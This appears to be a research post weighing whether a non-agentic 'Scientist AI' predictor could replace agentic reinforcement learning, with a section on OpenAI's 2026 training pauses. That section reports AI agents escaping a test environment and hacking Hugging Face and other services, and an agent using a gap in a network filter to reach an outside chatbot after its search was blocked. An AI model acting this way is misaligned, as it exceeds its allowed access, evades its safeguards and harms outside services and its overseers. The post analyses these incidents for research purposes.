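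Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is developing the idea. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the proof, proposes experiments to test its assumptions, and mentions current research on agentic extensions. LawZero's research page also lists an experimental paper on existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a chosen sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could often answer perfectly. The experiment might bear on whether a model can tell that it is in training, but it doesn't test a Scientist AI.

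None of these papers gives benchmark scores for a trained predictor of this kind, so it's too early to call it a practical substitute for agentic RL. For scientific work, it would have to predict results and generate ideas as well as frontier models do. For long tasks, the predictor and its surrounding code would have to match trained agents on tests such as DeepSWE and OSWorld 2.0 at a reasonable cost. The predictor could be useful as a guardrail without doing either, because it would only have to recognise harmful actions reliably, but it would then accompany agentic RL rather than replace it.

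### Running a predictor in a loop

A predictor that has never trained as an agent can still be part of one. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, who described a tool and an agent as sharing the same first step, which is to calculate the action that best achieves some result. A tool then shows the answer to a person, while an agent carries it out. Code around a predictor could do this repeatedly:

1. It lists possible actions.
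2. It asks the predictor how likely each one is to lead to success and how likely to cause harm.
3. It rejects actions that are too risky and carries out the most promising of the rest.
4. It adds the result to the context and starts again.

For a bug fix, the predictor might estimate that running the tests gives a 70% chance of eventual success and submitting immediately gives 40%. The code would run the tests, although the predictor has no preference between the two. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor in an agent. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that, under their design, any choices made outside the predictor should follow written criteria that others can audit.

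Making such a loop work well is harder, as AutoGPT's failures showed. The value of an early action depends on what the agent does later, and no program can check every possible sequence of actions. Surge AI's trained model took a median of 98 steps on DeepSWE, and ten options at each step would give 10^98 sequences. The predictor would have to learn from experience or from its data which early actions tend to lead to success. Choosing the action with the highest estimated chance of success also favours actions whose chances the predictor has overestimated.

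The predictor could learn about long tasks from records of other agents' work, but as with Kimi-Dev, those agents might have learned through agentic RL. Under the Scientist AI design, the predictor's deployed answers also can't feed back into its training, so like Ross's racing network, it might see few examples of the situations that its own mistakes create. It could still respond to new results within a session, but the rule excludes the on-the-job learning that Dwarkesh Patel wants. The rule is central to the safety argument, so LawZero can't simply drop it to get a better agent.

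### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI interrupted some of its RL training twice in 2026, which offers a little evidence of how much it relied on that training. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. At that point, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned RL run but continued smaller-scale training.

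The second pause began in September. OpenAI was training an agent to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using stored web pages. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried to reach other search engines. That failed, so it used a gap in the network filter to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to its incident report (quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, 2026). The wording doesn't make clear whether training without tools stopped too. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

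News reports date this incident differently. Singh, a Reuters reporter, gives 2 September, while Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) gives 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, which also matches OpenAI's incident report.

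*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training. OpenAI had already intended the September environment to work offline, so this was a smaller change than it sounds. Agents can still practise searching stored web pages. OpenAI evidently considers this useful enough to continue, although DeepSeek used live web search to train V3.2.

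The pauses confirm that OpenAI used RL with tools in training its most capable models. To continue this training, the company accepted new security standards, which it said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and monitoring, which it estimated adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. OpenAI could have avoided some of this expense if text-only training had worked just as well.

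But the delay from the pauses doesn't measure the value of agentic RL alone. The pauses also affected models that OpenAI uses internally, so some of the delay may have come from losing their help with research. After the July attack, OpenAI temporarily stopped runs that could execute code, which could include training on single-shot patches at level 1. It chose what to pause based on the risk of another escape, not on how much each kind of training improved its models.

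The pauses were also too short to show up in measures of progress. At the frontier's estimated rate of 14 points a year, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 0.5 points in two weeks and 0.4 in 11 days, so even a complete halt would be hard to detect. Six months without agentic RL would be a better test, since the index would rise about 7 points in that time at the same rate. If OpenAI spent the freed compute on pretraining and text-only RL, its models' scores on long tasks would show how well those methods could replace agentic RL.
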